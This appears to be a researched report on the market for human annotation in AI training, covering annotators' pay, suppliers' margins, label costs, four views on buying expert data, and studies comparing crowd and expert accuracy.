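| Medicine and nursing | December 2026 | $37–180, depending on platform | AITraining.jobs |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 2025–26 | $110–130 | Lu |
| Civil rights attorneys | October 2026 | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
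| Law | December 2026 | $20–141, depending on platform | AITraining.jobs |

The table shows a large gap between generalists' and professionals' pay, but no clear rise in pay within any one profession. The $400 for civil rights attorneys is the top of the range in a narrow specialism. In December, the best-paying platform for law offered a median of $141, not far above what Mercor offered lawyers in Lu's guide. The apparent jump for scientists comes from comparing biologists' pay with physicists' pay.

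Rates also vary widely between platforms. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered US residents a median of $300 an hour in December, while a smaller company, Volga Partners, offered $24. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of this variation reflects differences in the jobs, since a platform that mostly wants surgeons will have a higher median than one that mostly wants nurses.

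Average pay figures depend heavily on which job advertisements they include. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants that draws largely on general job sites such as Glassdoor and ZipRecruiter, gives an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, with $12 to $25 for beginners and $75 to $200 or more for experts. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which covers specialised platforms, gives a median of $50 an hour in December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. Both publishers want people to apply. A count of advertisements is also a poor guide to how many people earn each rate, because one advertisement may be for a single physicist, while Mercor hired 455 finance experts at $150 an hour for one project.

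Mercor's generalist role at $50 to $60 suggests that high pay is not limited to specialists. Mercor asked applicants for current or recent master's study, or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience. They would write research questions, answers and evaluation materials, which is harder than picking the better of two replies. The role is generalist in that it requires no particular subject, but it has little in common with crowdwork, so its rate is not evidence that the price of an ordinary comparison has tripled since HREF paid $16.

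### What annotators earn

An annotator's income depends on the number of paid hours as well as the advertised rate. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week in about 2025. That comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. 30% received pay for that time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes about $11.75 per hour at the computer. The sample may not be typical, because the survey was small and its organisers, a union and a campaign group, want better conditions for these workers.

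Experts face the same problem at higher rates. In August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate of $110 an hour that EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports for October. Average earnings were therefore about $670 a week if the daily figure covers only weekdays, or about $930 if it includes weekends. Individual earnings varied widely. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor, with years of experience in data work, earned in a week.

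Some annotators also work unrecorded hours. In Dzieza's feature, as translated by 凤凰网, a screenwriter named Chris switched off Mercor's time-tracking software to read instructions, and again whenever a task was about to exceed its time limit, because colleagues who ran over tended to disappear from the project. On another project, a retail expert's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If someone paid $60 an hour still needs eight hours but records only three and a half, the real rate is $26.25 an hour. The retail expert switched off the timer and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help instead, so the developer may have received chatbot output when it was paying for human work.

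### Why average pay rose

Average pay can rise because developers hire more expensive kinds of worker or because they pay more for the same work. If experts supply 10% of a developer's annotation hours at $95 an hour and generalists supply the rest at $21, the average is $28.40 an hour. If the experts' share then grows to 70% and the generalists' rate falls to $16, the average rises to $71.30, about two and a half times as much, even though neither group's rate has risen. The change in who does the work adds $44.40, and the fall in the generalists' rate subtracts $1.50.

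The shares in that example are invented, but most of the evidence fits its pattern. xAI cut its generalists and advertised for more expensive specialists. On Prolific, where HREF recruited its annotators, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that the company's average rate was $95 an hour, and that competitors such as Scale and Surge paid about $30. Foody had a commercial interest in the comparison, but if it is roughly right, much of the difference must come from the people and tasks each company had at the time, since Surge now advertises some of the highest rates in the market.

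Mercor's reported average then rose from $95 to $110, or 16%, in about a year. The price of the same work could have risen, or Mercor could have had more physicians and fewer copywriters. Separating the two would require rates for the same task and qualifications at different dates. Nobody seems to have published these, and the closest available comparisons mostly show rates falling.

The best-documented pay cut came in November 2025, when contractors moved from Musen, Mercor's cancelled project for Meta, to Nova, and their pay fell from $21 an hour to $16. One of them told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Nova allowed more hours a week, but someone who had worked 20 hours on Musen would need more than 26 on Nova to earn the same. Another worker described a project that Mercor shut down and replaced with a similar one that paid $10 less.

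Rates have fallen on more skilled work too. Katya, the former content marketer, wrote rubrics on her first Mercor project and later joined an almost identical one that paid $8 an hour less. The new project also required her to find questions the model got wrong, in the same time as before. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and lower pay.

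Scale AI's contractors made similar complaints about pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and less work, according to *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, Briefly's extract from Business Insider. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week reports that effective pay on Scale's Outlier platform fell from about $50 an hour to about $20, and that one project offered three minutes of work every two days, for 99 cents.

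These accounts are obviously biased towards pay cuts, because workers seldom contact journalists about raises. But it is plausible that some rates are falling. In August 2025, Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Suppliers can therefore choose from many writers and recent graduates who have few other options, but the same isn't true of radiologists. Pay for the same work may be falling for some annotators and rising for others. The only part of the overall increase that the evidence clearly supports is the part that comes from a change in who does the work.

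### The supplier's share

The difference between what the developer pays and what the annotators receive has to cover the supplier's recruiting, software, staff and profit. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so the developer pays about one and a half times what the annotators receive, or about $142 for $95 of annotator pay.

Mercor's share has been growing. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. It forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, the markup on that pay is

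1 / (1 − gross margin).

An hour for which the annotator receives $95 cost the developer about $130 in 2025 and would cost $216 at the margin Mercor forecasts for 2030. The markup on labour may not rise that far, because Mercor expects its business mix to change. Selling the same training environment repeatedly would raise the company's margin without making an annotator's hour more expensive. Mercor was also raising money when it made the forecasts.

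Other suppliers' margins are harder to establish, especially when they sell finished data at a price per item, because the developer may never learn the hourly rate. If the price is fixed in advance, the supplier keeps whatever it saves by paying annotators less or giving them less time.

### The cost of one usable label

Hourly rates become comparable once they are converted into the cost of a usable label, an annotation that has passed review and can enter training or testing. A simple formula is

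cost per usable label = pay × markup × hours × (1 + review share) ÷ acceptance rate.

The review share is the cost of checking an item divided by the cost of producing it. The acceptance rate is the fraction of items that pass review. Dividing the cost per item by this rate spreads the cost of failed items over the usable ones, assuming nobody repairs the failures.

The inputs below are illustrative. A developer might ask three generalists to compare the same two answers and take the majority's choice, or pay one expert to write a rubric for the question.

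| | Three generalist comparisons | One expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $20 | $95 |
| Markup | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Time | 5 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Review share | 0 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 80% |
| Cost | $7.50 | about $534 |

Each comparison costs $20 × 1.5 × 1/12, or $2.50. The expert's two hours cost $285 with the markup, and review raises that to $427.50. Dividing by 0.8 gives about $534 per rubric. For the earlier order of 2,000 questions about combining medicines, the comparisons would cost $15,000 and the rubrics nearly $1.07 million.

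The rubric costs about 71 times as much as the three comparisons, and time contributes more to the difference than pay. The expert spends 120 minutes, 8 times the 15 minutes the three generalists spend in total, and earns 4.75 times as much per hour. Review adds a factor of 1.5 and rejected work a factor of 1.25. If experts made the three comparisons in five minutes each, with no review, the total would be about $36. If generalists could write the rubric in two hours, with the same review and acceptance rate, it would still cost $112.50. The rubric takes 24 times as long as a single comparison, so pay matters even less relative to time in that case.

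This also explains why suppliers press annotators to work faster. Halving the time for a rubric saves as much as halving the expert's pay. But if the faster pace lowers the acceptance rate from 80% to 40%, the cost per usable rubric is still $534. For the retail expert, whose time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half, the shorter limit saves money only if the acceptance rate stays above about 44% of its earlier level. A reviewer who approves chatbot-written work keeps the acceptance rate high without improving the labels.

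The formula leaves out costs that do not grow with the number of items, such as writing the specification and testing applicants. gadallon describes a freelancer who received $300 for a trial at Mercor. If that person then produced ten usable rubrics, the trial would add $45 to the cost of each, including the markup. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, so the cost of recruiting her was spread over few items.

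A comparison and a rubric are also different products. If a grading model reuses a $534 rubric for a thousand attempts, the expert's work costs about 53 cents per attempt, plus the model's computing. Comparisons can also be reused, through the reward model. The price of an item doesn't measure how much a model learns from it.

### Human data and computing budgets

Lu cites an estimate from a 2025 TIME investigation that each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. The figure is not from published accounts, and it is probably out of date, since Mercor's annualised revenue alone had reached $2 billion by June 2026, most of it from such developers.

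Computing costs far more. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on it, according to an article that draws on the company's IPO filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That figure and the $1 billion for human data cover different developers and periods, and computing also serves customers as well as training models. But even if Anthropic spread the $567 billion over ten years, it would spend almost $57 billion a year, and $1 billion of human data would be less than 2% of that. If human-data spending had since tripled, it would still be only about 5%. A developer with a budget like that could afford to pay annotators much more, so the falling rates on projects like Musen probably depend more on how easily suppliers can replace annotators than on what developers can spend.

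## Four views on whether expert annotation is worth buying

AI developers can afford to hire experts, but it is less clear whether experts are worth the money. People in the industry hold four broad views. Suppliers of expert data tend to argue that expert judgement is now the scarcest input to training. Others would rather choose annotators by testing their skills, regardless of their degrees. Some regard experts as a temporary expense, because they think automatic grading can replace them in a field once someone has written down its standards. Some safety researchers think that relying on experts only postpones a harder problem, since models will eventually know more than the experts do.

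### Expert judgement as the scarce input

The companies that make this case most forcefully also profit from it. Mechanize, a start-up, builds training environments for AI developers, and Mercor and Surge AI sell environments alongside other expert data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models have mastered the basics. What they still lack is specialists' tacit knowledge, much of which nobody has written down.
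2. A model cannot reliably grade work at the limit of its own ability, so a more capable person has to set the standard.
3. Data and computing are complementary, and a developer that badly underinvests in one wastes most of what it spends on the other.
4. Developers should therefore buy fewer and better tasks, and pay more for each task as the computing it uses becomes more expensive.

The claim about tacit knowledge comes from *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay for Mechanize by Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025). They accept that verifiable rewards are necessary, but doubt that a simple scoring script could determine whether a model would make an effective lawyer. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, has made similar arguments for longer-established products. He wrote in *Welcome to The Era of Evals* in June 2025 that AI developers faced "a dire shortage of relevant evaluations" (Foody, 2025).

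In a 2026 talk, published by Sequoia Capital as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody added that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains", with exceptions such as mathematics. Foody argued that a developer trying to improve Anthropic's model Fable can't rely on Fable to write the criteria for its own mistakes, because it might get half of them wrong, which is too much noise for training.

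A tax question from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, shows the kind of mistake these companies have in mind. A client named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. OpenAI's Astra correctly answered that either date preserves a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but none of its five attempts included a warning that Anna would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. As with the missing kidney warning, anyone who only checks the answer against the question would miss this omission.

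The best agent passed 10.8% of the tax tasks, but an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so an agent can do most of a job well and still fail.

Suppliers also argue that much work remains. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing benchmarks cover barely or not at all. The estimate rests on 29 benchmarks, and Mercor concedes that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low. Models may also already be good at tasks that no benchmark measures.

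Expert data might become more valuable as models improve. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue points out that a dataset that makes a system 1% better can be worth a great deal if it lets the system do all of a job instead of 99% of it. At 99%, an employer still needs someone to find and do the rest.

None of this necessarily favours expert networks. Besiroglu and colleagues want full-time specialists who spend months on their tasks, and they reject "high-skill contractors working sporadically without sustained context", which fairly describes Katya's work for Mercor. The industry also still uses cheap labour, as Perrigo (2025) objected in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* soon after the essay came out.

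### When expert labels pay for themselves

Let V(expert) be what a model trained on expert labels is worth to its developer, and V(other) what the same model would be worth if the developer used the best cheaper alternative, such as generalists' labels. Let C(expert) and C(other) be what the two sets of labels cost. The developer should buy the expert labels when

V(expert) − V(other) > C(expert) − C(other).

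The right-hand side is fairly easy to estimate. By the earlier figures, experts' rubrics for 2,000 questions about combining medicines cost about $1.05 million more than generalists' comparisons. The rubrics are worth buying if they make the chatbot at least that much more valuable to the developer than the comparisons would.

Nobody outside the AI labs can observe the left-hand side. To measure it, a developer would have to train the model both ways and put a price on the difference, which might be extra subscribers, fewer dangerous answers or a higher leaderboard position. Even the developer probably has only an estimate, because a full training run is too expensive to repeat for every dataset.

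Some suppliers also try to estimate it. According to Chen in *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), Surge trains its own models on its workers' output and checks whether the models improve. This gives Surge some evidence of how the data affects a model, but not of what the improvement would be worth to a customer.

Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor sets prices by working backwards from what a goal is worth to the customer and how many tasks would achieve it. Mercor also considers its own costs, so a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs it $1,500 before any margin. Its prices range from $50 to $10,000 a task. A high price may therefore mean that the buyer expects a large gain, but it isn't evidence that the buyer got one. The developer also keeps less of the gain as Mercor gets better at estimating it.

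### The argument from the cost of computing

Mechanize has an argument that seems to avoid the unknown term. If a task is badly designed or graded, the computing behind a model's many attempts at it teaches the model little. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much money is at stake. The computing cost of one task is

attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token × training runs.

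Developers measure text in tokens, which are fragments of words. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts, as in the training of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and five training runs. They use a price of $15 per million tokens, which xAI charged customers for text from its Grok 4 model. In August 2025 a typical attempt at an advanced task took about 100,000 tokens, and they expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. The table adds a rough guess for the ibuprofen question.

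| Task | Tokens per attempt | Computing for one run | Computing for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen question | 2,000 | $1.92 | $9.60 |
| Advanced task, August 2025 | 100,000 | $96 | $480 |
| Advanced task, forecast for 2026 | 500,000 | $480 | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense for a developer to spend only $100 on a task if it is going to spend $2,400 on computing for it. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

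The arithmetic supports a smaller increase than that. Replacing a $100 task with a $500 one adds $400, which pays for itself if the better task keeps 17% of the $2,400 from being wasted. A $2,000 task adds $1,900, so it would have to save 79%. For the ibuprofen question, savings on computing could never cover a $534 rubric, so a developer would have to buy it for safer answers.

The $2,400 may also be too high. Erdil and colleagues use xAI's selling price because a developer could sell the computing to customers instead of training with it. This is reasonable if customers would buy all of it. But if the real cost is a third of the selling price, the five runs cost $800, and even saving all of that would not cover the extra $1,900.

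On the other hand, a developer presumably expects a trained model to be worth more than the computing used to train it. If useful training is worth three times what the computing costs, the $2,000 task has to save only 26%. Bad grading can also teach the model errors, which is worse than teaching it nothing. Both points help Mechanize's case, but they depend on what a developer's training is worth, which outsiders can't see either.

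Prices have moved roughly as Mechanize predicted. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, and heard that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Later that year Foody gave $2,000 as an example of what a customer might pay for a legal task.

Whether labels are cheap compared with computing depends on which computing you count. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. They count only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments. Barber and Denain compare broader budgets. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, while OpenAI's spending on computing for research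 and development was heading for about $19 billion in 2026.

Mercor's own example looks more like Zhu and Kang's. In a training run that Foody described, 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of computing, or about $278 each. At $2,000 a task, the data would cost $3.6 million, over seven times as much as the computing. A developer would pay that only if it believed the data made the model much better, since avoiding $500,000 of wasted computing wouldn't justify the price.

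### Tested skill in place of degrees

Erik Duhaime founded Centaur Labs, a company that labels medical data and sells a different approach to quality. The case for it, taken as far as it will go, is this:

1. Professionals don't necessarily know how good they are at a particular task, so the buyer should measure it.
2. People make different mistakes, and several opinions together are usually more accurate than one.
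3. Choosing people by their results and pooling their answers costs less than paying for credentials.
4. Trained generalists can therefore do most annotation, while experts supply reference answers and settle the hard cases.

Duhaime told MIT News that dermatologists will say they are good just because they are dermatologists, and he compared choosing annotators to assembling a trivia team. Centaur Labs' *How multiple opinions drive huge gains in data labeling accuracy* claims that combining opinions, often five or more per case, gives better labels than individual board-certified physicians do. But the company calls its annotators a "network of experts", so its results, even taken at face value, support measuring annotators' performance and pooling their opinions more than they support hiring generalists.

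The argument for generalists is strongest for quick tasks. At the earlier rates and markup, a five-minute comparison costs $2.50 from a generalist and $11.88 from an expert, so a developer can buy four generalists' opinions for less than one expert's. Majority voting removes many accidental mistakes, but not those caused by a gap in knowledge that all four share.

Surge's position is between Duhaime's and Mechanize's. Chen told Lenny's Podcast that it was "completely wrong" to think that a company could "throw bodies at a problem" and get good data. Surge records its workers' backgrounds, but it also collects thousands of signals about how they perform, including their keystrokes, speed and reviews. Chen's example is an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless reviewer checks only that it is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon", and so approves many bad poems. Recognising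 the good ones takes judgement that no degree guarantees. Surge benefits if buyers believe this, because they then need a supplier that has measured its workers' performance.

Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees also doubted the value of credentials. A researcher said that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, might be better than an AI researcher at working out what models can't yet do. The founder of an environment start-up said that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that managing them and controlling quality was harder. If that is typical, developers are short of well-managed experts rather than experts in general, and a higher hourly rate won't necessarily solve the shortage.

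### Experts until someone writes down the standards

Foody attributes the next position to researchers who believe that AI will inevitably exceed humans at every task. It also draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that methods relying on more computing eventually beat those relying on human expertise. AI developers would benefit if it were true, since they could cut their data bills and stop sharing their plans with suppliers that also work for their competitors. Its premises are roughly these:

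1. Once experts have written down a field's standards, a program or a model can apply them to any number of attempts.
2. As models improve, they can also help to write the tasks and standards.
3. Expert annotation is therefore a one-off cost in each field, and the need for it ends when the model has learnt the work.

The clearest examples are mathematics and coding, where SemiAnalysis reports that reinforcement learning worked best. Models can take over part of the work in other fields too. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that AIs helping to build training environments will probably have a substantial effect. Foody suggested that in cyber defence, an attacking agent and a defending agent could sometimes replace human graders.

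Even Surge's tax example can be read this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned Anna's deadline in all five attempts, so a grader based on Opus might have noticed that Astra left it out. A developer whose model is behind the leaders can often learn from a better one, and may need fewer experts than the leaders do. But someone still had to know that the deadline mattered before Surge could mark either model.

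*The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) compares filing taxes once with teaching a model to file them forever, and describes the teaching as a fixed cost. Its evidence comes from Mercor, which has a commercial interest in expert annotation. On one project, 100 people looked for mistakes made by an advanced agent. At first they all found some easily, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

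Foody concludes that human data will be necessary as long as people can do things that agents can't. The story also suggests that this data will get more expensive, because 100 people will produce far fewer ten-hour tasks than quick questions of the kind the model used to get wrong.

Others make the same reply about the whole market. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* observes that the role of human data has changed at each stage of AI development but never disappeared. willdepue argues that by the time AI labs no longer need data, "it's probably over for everything else too". This may reassure an investor in Mercor, but it doesn't much help a developer choose what to buy, because demand for experts overall could grow for years while demand for tax advisers collapsed.

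Data with a short useful life can still be worth buying. A set of rubrics that becomes obsolete in six months meets the break-even condition if the better model earns enough during those months, but the developer shouldn't value the rubrics as though their advantage will last.

### When models pass the experts

The other three positions all concern the price of good judgement. A group of safety researchers is more worried that, for some work, no price will buy it:

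1. Training on human judgements works only as long as the judges can tell good work from bad.
2. Models will outperform the best experts at many important tasks.
3. At that point a developer can't hire someone better, and training may reward work that merely looks good to experts.
4. Developers therefore need scalable oversight, meaning methods by which people could supervise AI work that they cannot reliably judge unaided.

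In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed practising alignment on models that still know less than experts. In this approach, called sandwiching, people who know less than the model try to get reliable work out of it, and experts who know more than the model judge how well they did. In Cotra's medical example, a successful method would let people with no medical training get good advice from a model that no clinician helped train.

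In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of this. They eventually want a method so trustworthy that "we will no longer need the experts", so they value experts for testing the method while there are still experts who can. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which would gain from a cheaper way to supervise its models. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering whether to fund such research. Chen was one of three co-authors from Surge, which supplied the participants and sells the kind of human judgement that the research aims to make less necessary.

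Chen also accepts that models will overtake people, and told Every (2026) that AI seemed likely to be capable soon of almost everything humans could do. OpenAI had just announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Chen, who as a child had wanted to be a mathematician, did not understand the proof and asked Claude and Gemini to explain it. Leading mathematicians could still assess the result, but most educated people would have had to trust one AI model's account of another's work, as Chen did.

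A commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that sandwiching would produce a solution. The commenter gave the example of a business owner who knows nothing about law and hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows how to write it down. People have faced this problem for centuries, the commenter argued, yet an owner who also knows the law still usually gets a better contract. Cotra agreed that the problem might require new ideas, but thought that working on it could help produce them. If a method worked in several fields and for people of different abilities, Cotra saw no particular reason for it to fail as soon as models became slightly better than the best humans.

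The research organisation Forethought makes a more optimistic argument about experts in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It calls the best data that developers can easily get from human expertise the "human-quality ceiling". Above that ceiling, AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build environments in which models learn to outperform the experts.

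This is a good reason to think models will keep improving, but a weaker reason to think people can supervise them. A pharmacist could notice that the earlier medical rubric took no points off for telling patients to stop their blood-pressure tablets. If the model knew more pharmacology than any pharmacist, perhaps nobody would notice such a gap.

### How far the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears when the views are applied to the same task at the same time. A developer could, without contradiction, pay pharmacists to write this year's rubrics, use tested generalists to check the wording, and have a model do the grading, while expecting to need fewer pharmacists next year and funding research on supervising models that know more than the pharmacists do. Chen holds parts of several of these positions. Foody accepts that teaching a model a task is a one-off cost but denies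 that the supply of tasks will soon run out.

The views conflict over where the next million dollars should go. Expert labels are the best use of it only if experts judge better than the alternatives, their judgements are meaningful even when they disagree, models learn more from their labels, and the advantage lasts as the work gets harder.

On accuracy, the question is whether experts outperform tested generalists, or models, by enough to justify the difference in price. Mechanize and Mercor's position depends on experts having an advantage that pooling several cheaper opinions can't match. Duhaime's approach depends on most of that advantage disappearing once the buyer selects annotators by their results. AI feedback can replace experts only if a model makes serious mistakes no more often than they do. A fair comparison would give experts, generalists and models the same items, and would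 separate the effect of people's knowledge from the effects of their degrees and pay.

Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer. A developer can average out mistakes, but if two good physicians genuinely disagree, a single expert's label records one opinion, and the model learns it as fact. In Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*, Chen argues that agreement between annotators is a poor measure of quality in complex work, such as poetry and even mathematics. Expert disagreement also makes automation harder, because it is hard to write down a field's standards if its experts don't share them.

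Better labels don't guarantee a better model, because training can average out random errors in a large, cheap dataset, while a small expert one may cover too few situations. The most useful comparison would therefore hold the budget and the amount of computing fixed. About $1.07 million would buy either 2,000 expert rubrics or about 427,000 single comparisons by generalists, and the developer needs to know which produces the better model. This training value is the part of the break-even condition that outsiders can't see, though published experiments might at least show which purchase has the higher value.

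The remaining dispute is whether experts will stay useful as tasks get harder. Suppliers expect experts to become more valuable, because fewer people can judge harder work. Cotra and Bowman's group expect the experts' advantage to end when models surpass them. Both could be right for a while, if fewer people can find a model's mistakes and each of them becomes more valuable. After that, the outcome depends on whether experts, alone or with help from AI, can find errors in work they could not have done themselves.

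## Whether experts judge more accurately than generalists or models

Whether several generalists' opinions are a better buy than one expert's depends on how often the generalists, taken together, pick the better answer.

### When a majority is right

Suppose five people judge the same pair independently, and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

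10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five judges work independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the vote is right 41% of the time, which is less accurate than a single judge.

| Each person is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
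| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

At the earlier prices of $2.50 for a generalist's comparison and $11.88 for an expert's, small differences in p determine which is the better buy. If the expert is right 90% of the time and generalists are right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three generalists is about as accurate as the expert and costs $7.50. If generalists are right only 70% of the time, matching the expert takes nine of them and costs $22.50. Adding generalists makes the result worse on the ibuprofen question if only one in five would choose the answer with the kidney warning, since a majority of five would choose it just 6% of the time.

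The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but one item in five misleads everybody, then each person must be right on 87.5% of the remaining items. A majority of five is then right on 79% of all items instead of 84%, and even a majority of a thousand could not get above 80%. Answers written in a confident tone can cause such shared mistakes, because they tend to mislead different readers in the same direction.

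### Tasks that most readers can do

The classic evidence in favour of crowds comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), in which Mechanical Turk workers did five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total. On the emotions, one expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.58 on average, while one worker's correlated with the experts' at 0.42. The researchers then averaged several workers' ratings and found that it took four workers, on average, to match one expert. Anger, disgust and sadness took only two workers and surprise took nine, while for fear even ten workers fell slightly short.

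The other tasks gave similar results. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time. In parts of the same dataset, experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items. In another task, workers chose which meaning of "president" fitted each of 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one passage, where nine of ten workers were right and the expert label wrongly identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

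Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. For example, anyone who reads the news can tell whether a headline is sad. Experts' main advantage on such a task is probably greater consistency, which can also be achieved cheaply by averaging several people's answers.

More recent work on hate speech supports the same conclusion, although the task is more open to dispute. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked German speakers on Prolific whether comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the majority on 106 of them (88.3%). Where the crowd had been unanimous, agreement was 96.3%. The expert also agreed with individual workers more often than the workers agreed with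 each other (0.65 versus 0.47, after correction for chance).

With only one expert, we can't tell who was right about the other 14 comments. Hakimi and colleagues also screened the crowd, recruiting eight people and keeping the six who passed a qualification test. The task required a feel for German political language, which a native speaker may well have without a relevant degree.

The wording of the question seems to have mattered a lot. In a first pilot, annotators decided in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then had annotators say first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a closely related measure. A developer that sees poor agreement among generalists might therefore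 try rewriting the instructions before paying for experts.

### Mistakes that a crowd shares

Crowdworkers judge good work less accurately than poor work. Translation researchers noticed this early, because machine translation improved before chatbots did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers had tested older and weaker systems. Their findings might not apply to better ones.

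*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowdworkers with professional translators as judges of ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations. Some sets were by human translators and the rest by leading machine systems. Both groups of judges rated the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked individual errors in each passage, counting most major errors as 5 points and most minor ones as 1.

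The two groups of professionals produced nearly the same rankings, and both put every human translation above every machine translation. Crowdworkers, however, ranked a machine system first from Chinese to English and one of the two human translations seventh. From English to German, they put two human translations at the top but a third in fifth place, behind two machine systems. Linguists had produced that third translation by rewording existing translations as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

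Voting would not have fixed this. Each system's score was already an average over 1,418 passages for German or 2,000 for Chinese, which reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of a shared preference for literal wording. The crowd also barely distinguished between the systems. Its average scores for the German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

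The comparison was slightly uneven, because three professionals rated each passage but only one crowdworker did. It also used the professionals' error marks as the standard, so it could not have shown that professionals as a group were wrong. Their ranking did have some outside support, because scores from many automatic programs were closer to the professionals' ratings than the official human ratings from that year's translation competition were. Crowdworkers produced those official ratings for Chinese to English.

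An answer's tone can also mislead crowdworkers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to be cautious or authoritative when summarising news articles, describing products and answering "how to" questions. Crowdworkers on Prolific then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

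| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Even if everything the crowdworkers marked was a real error, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in those answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. These ratios are approximate because the researchers checked only a sample.

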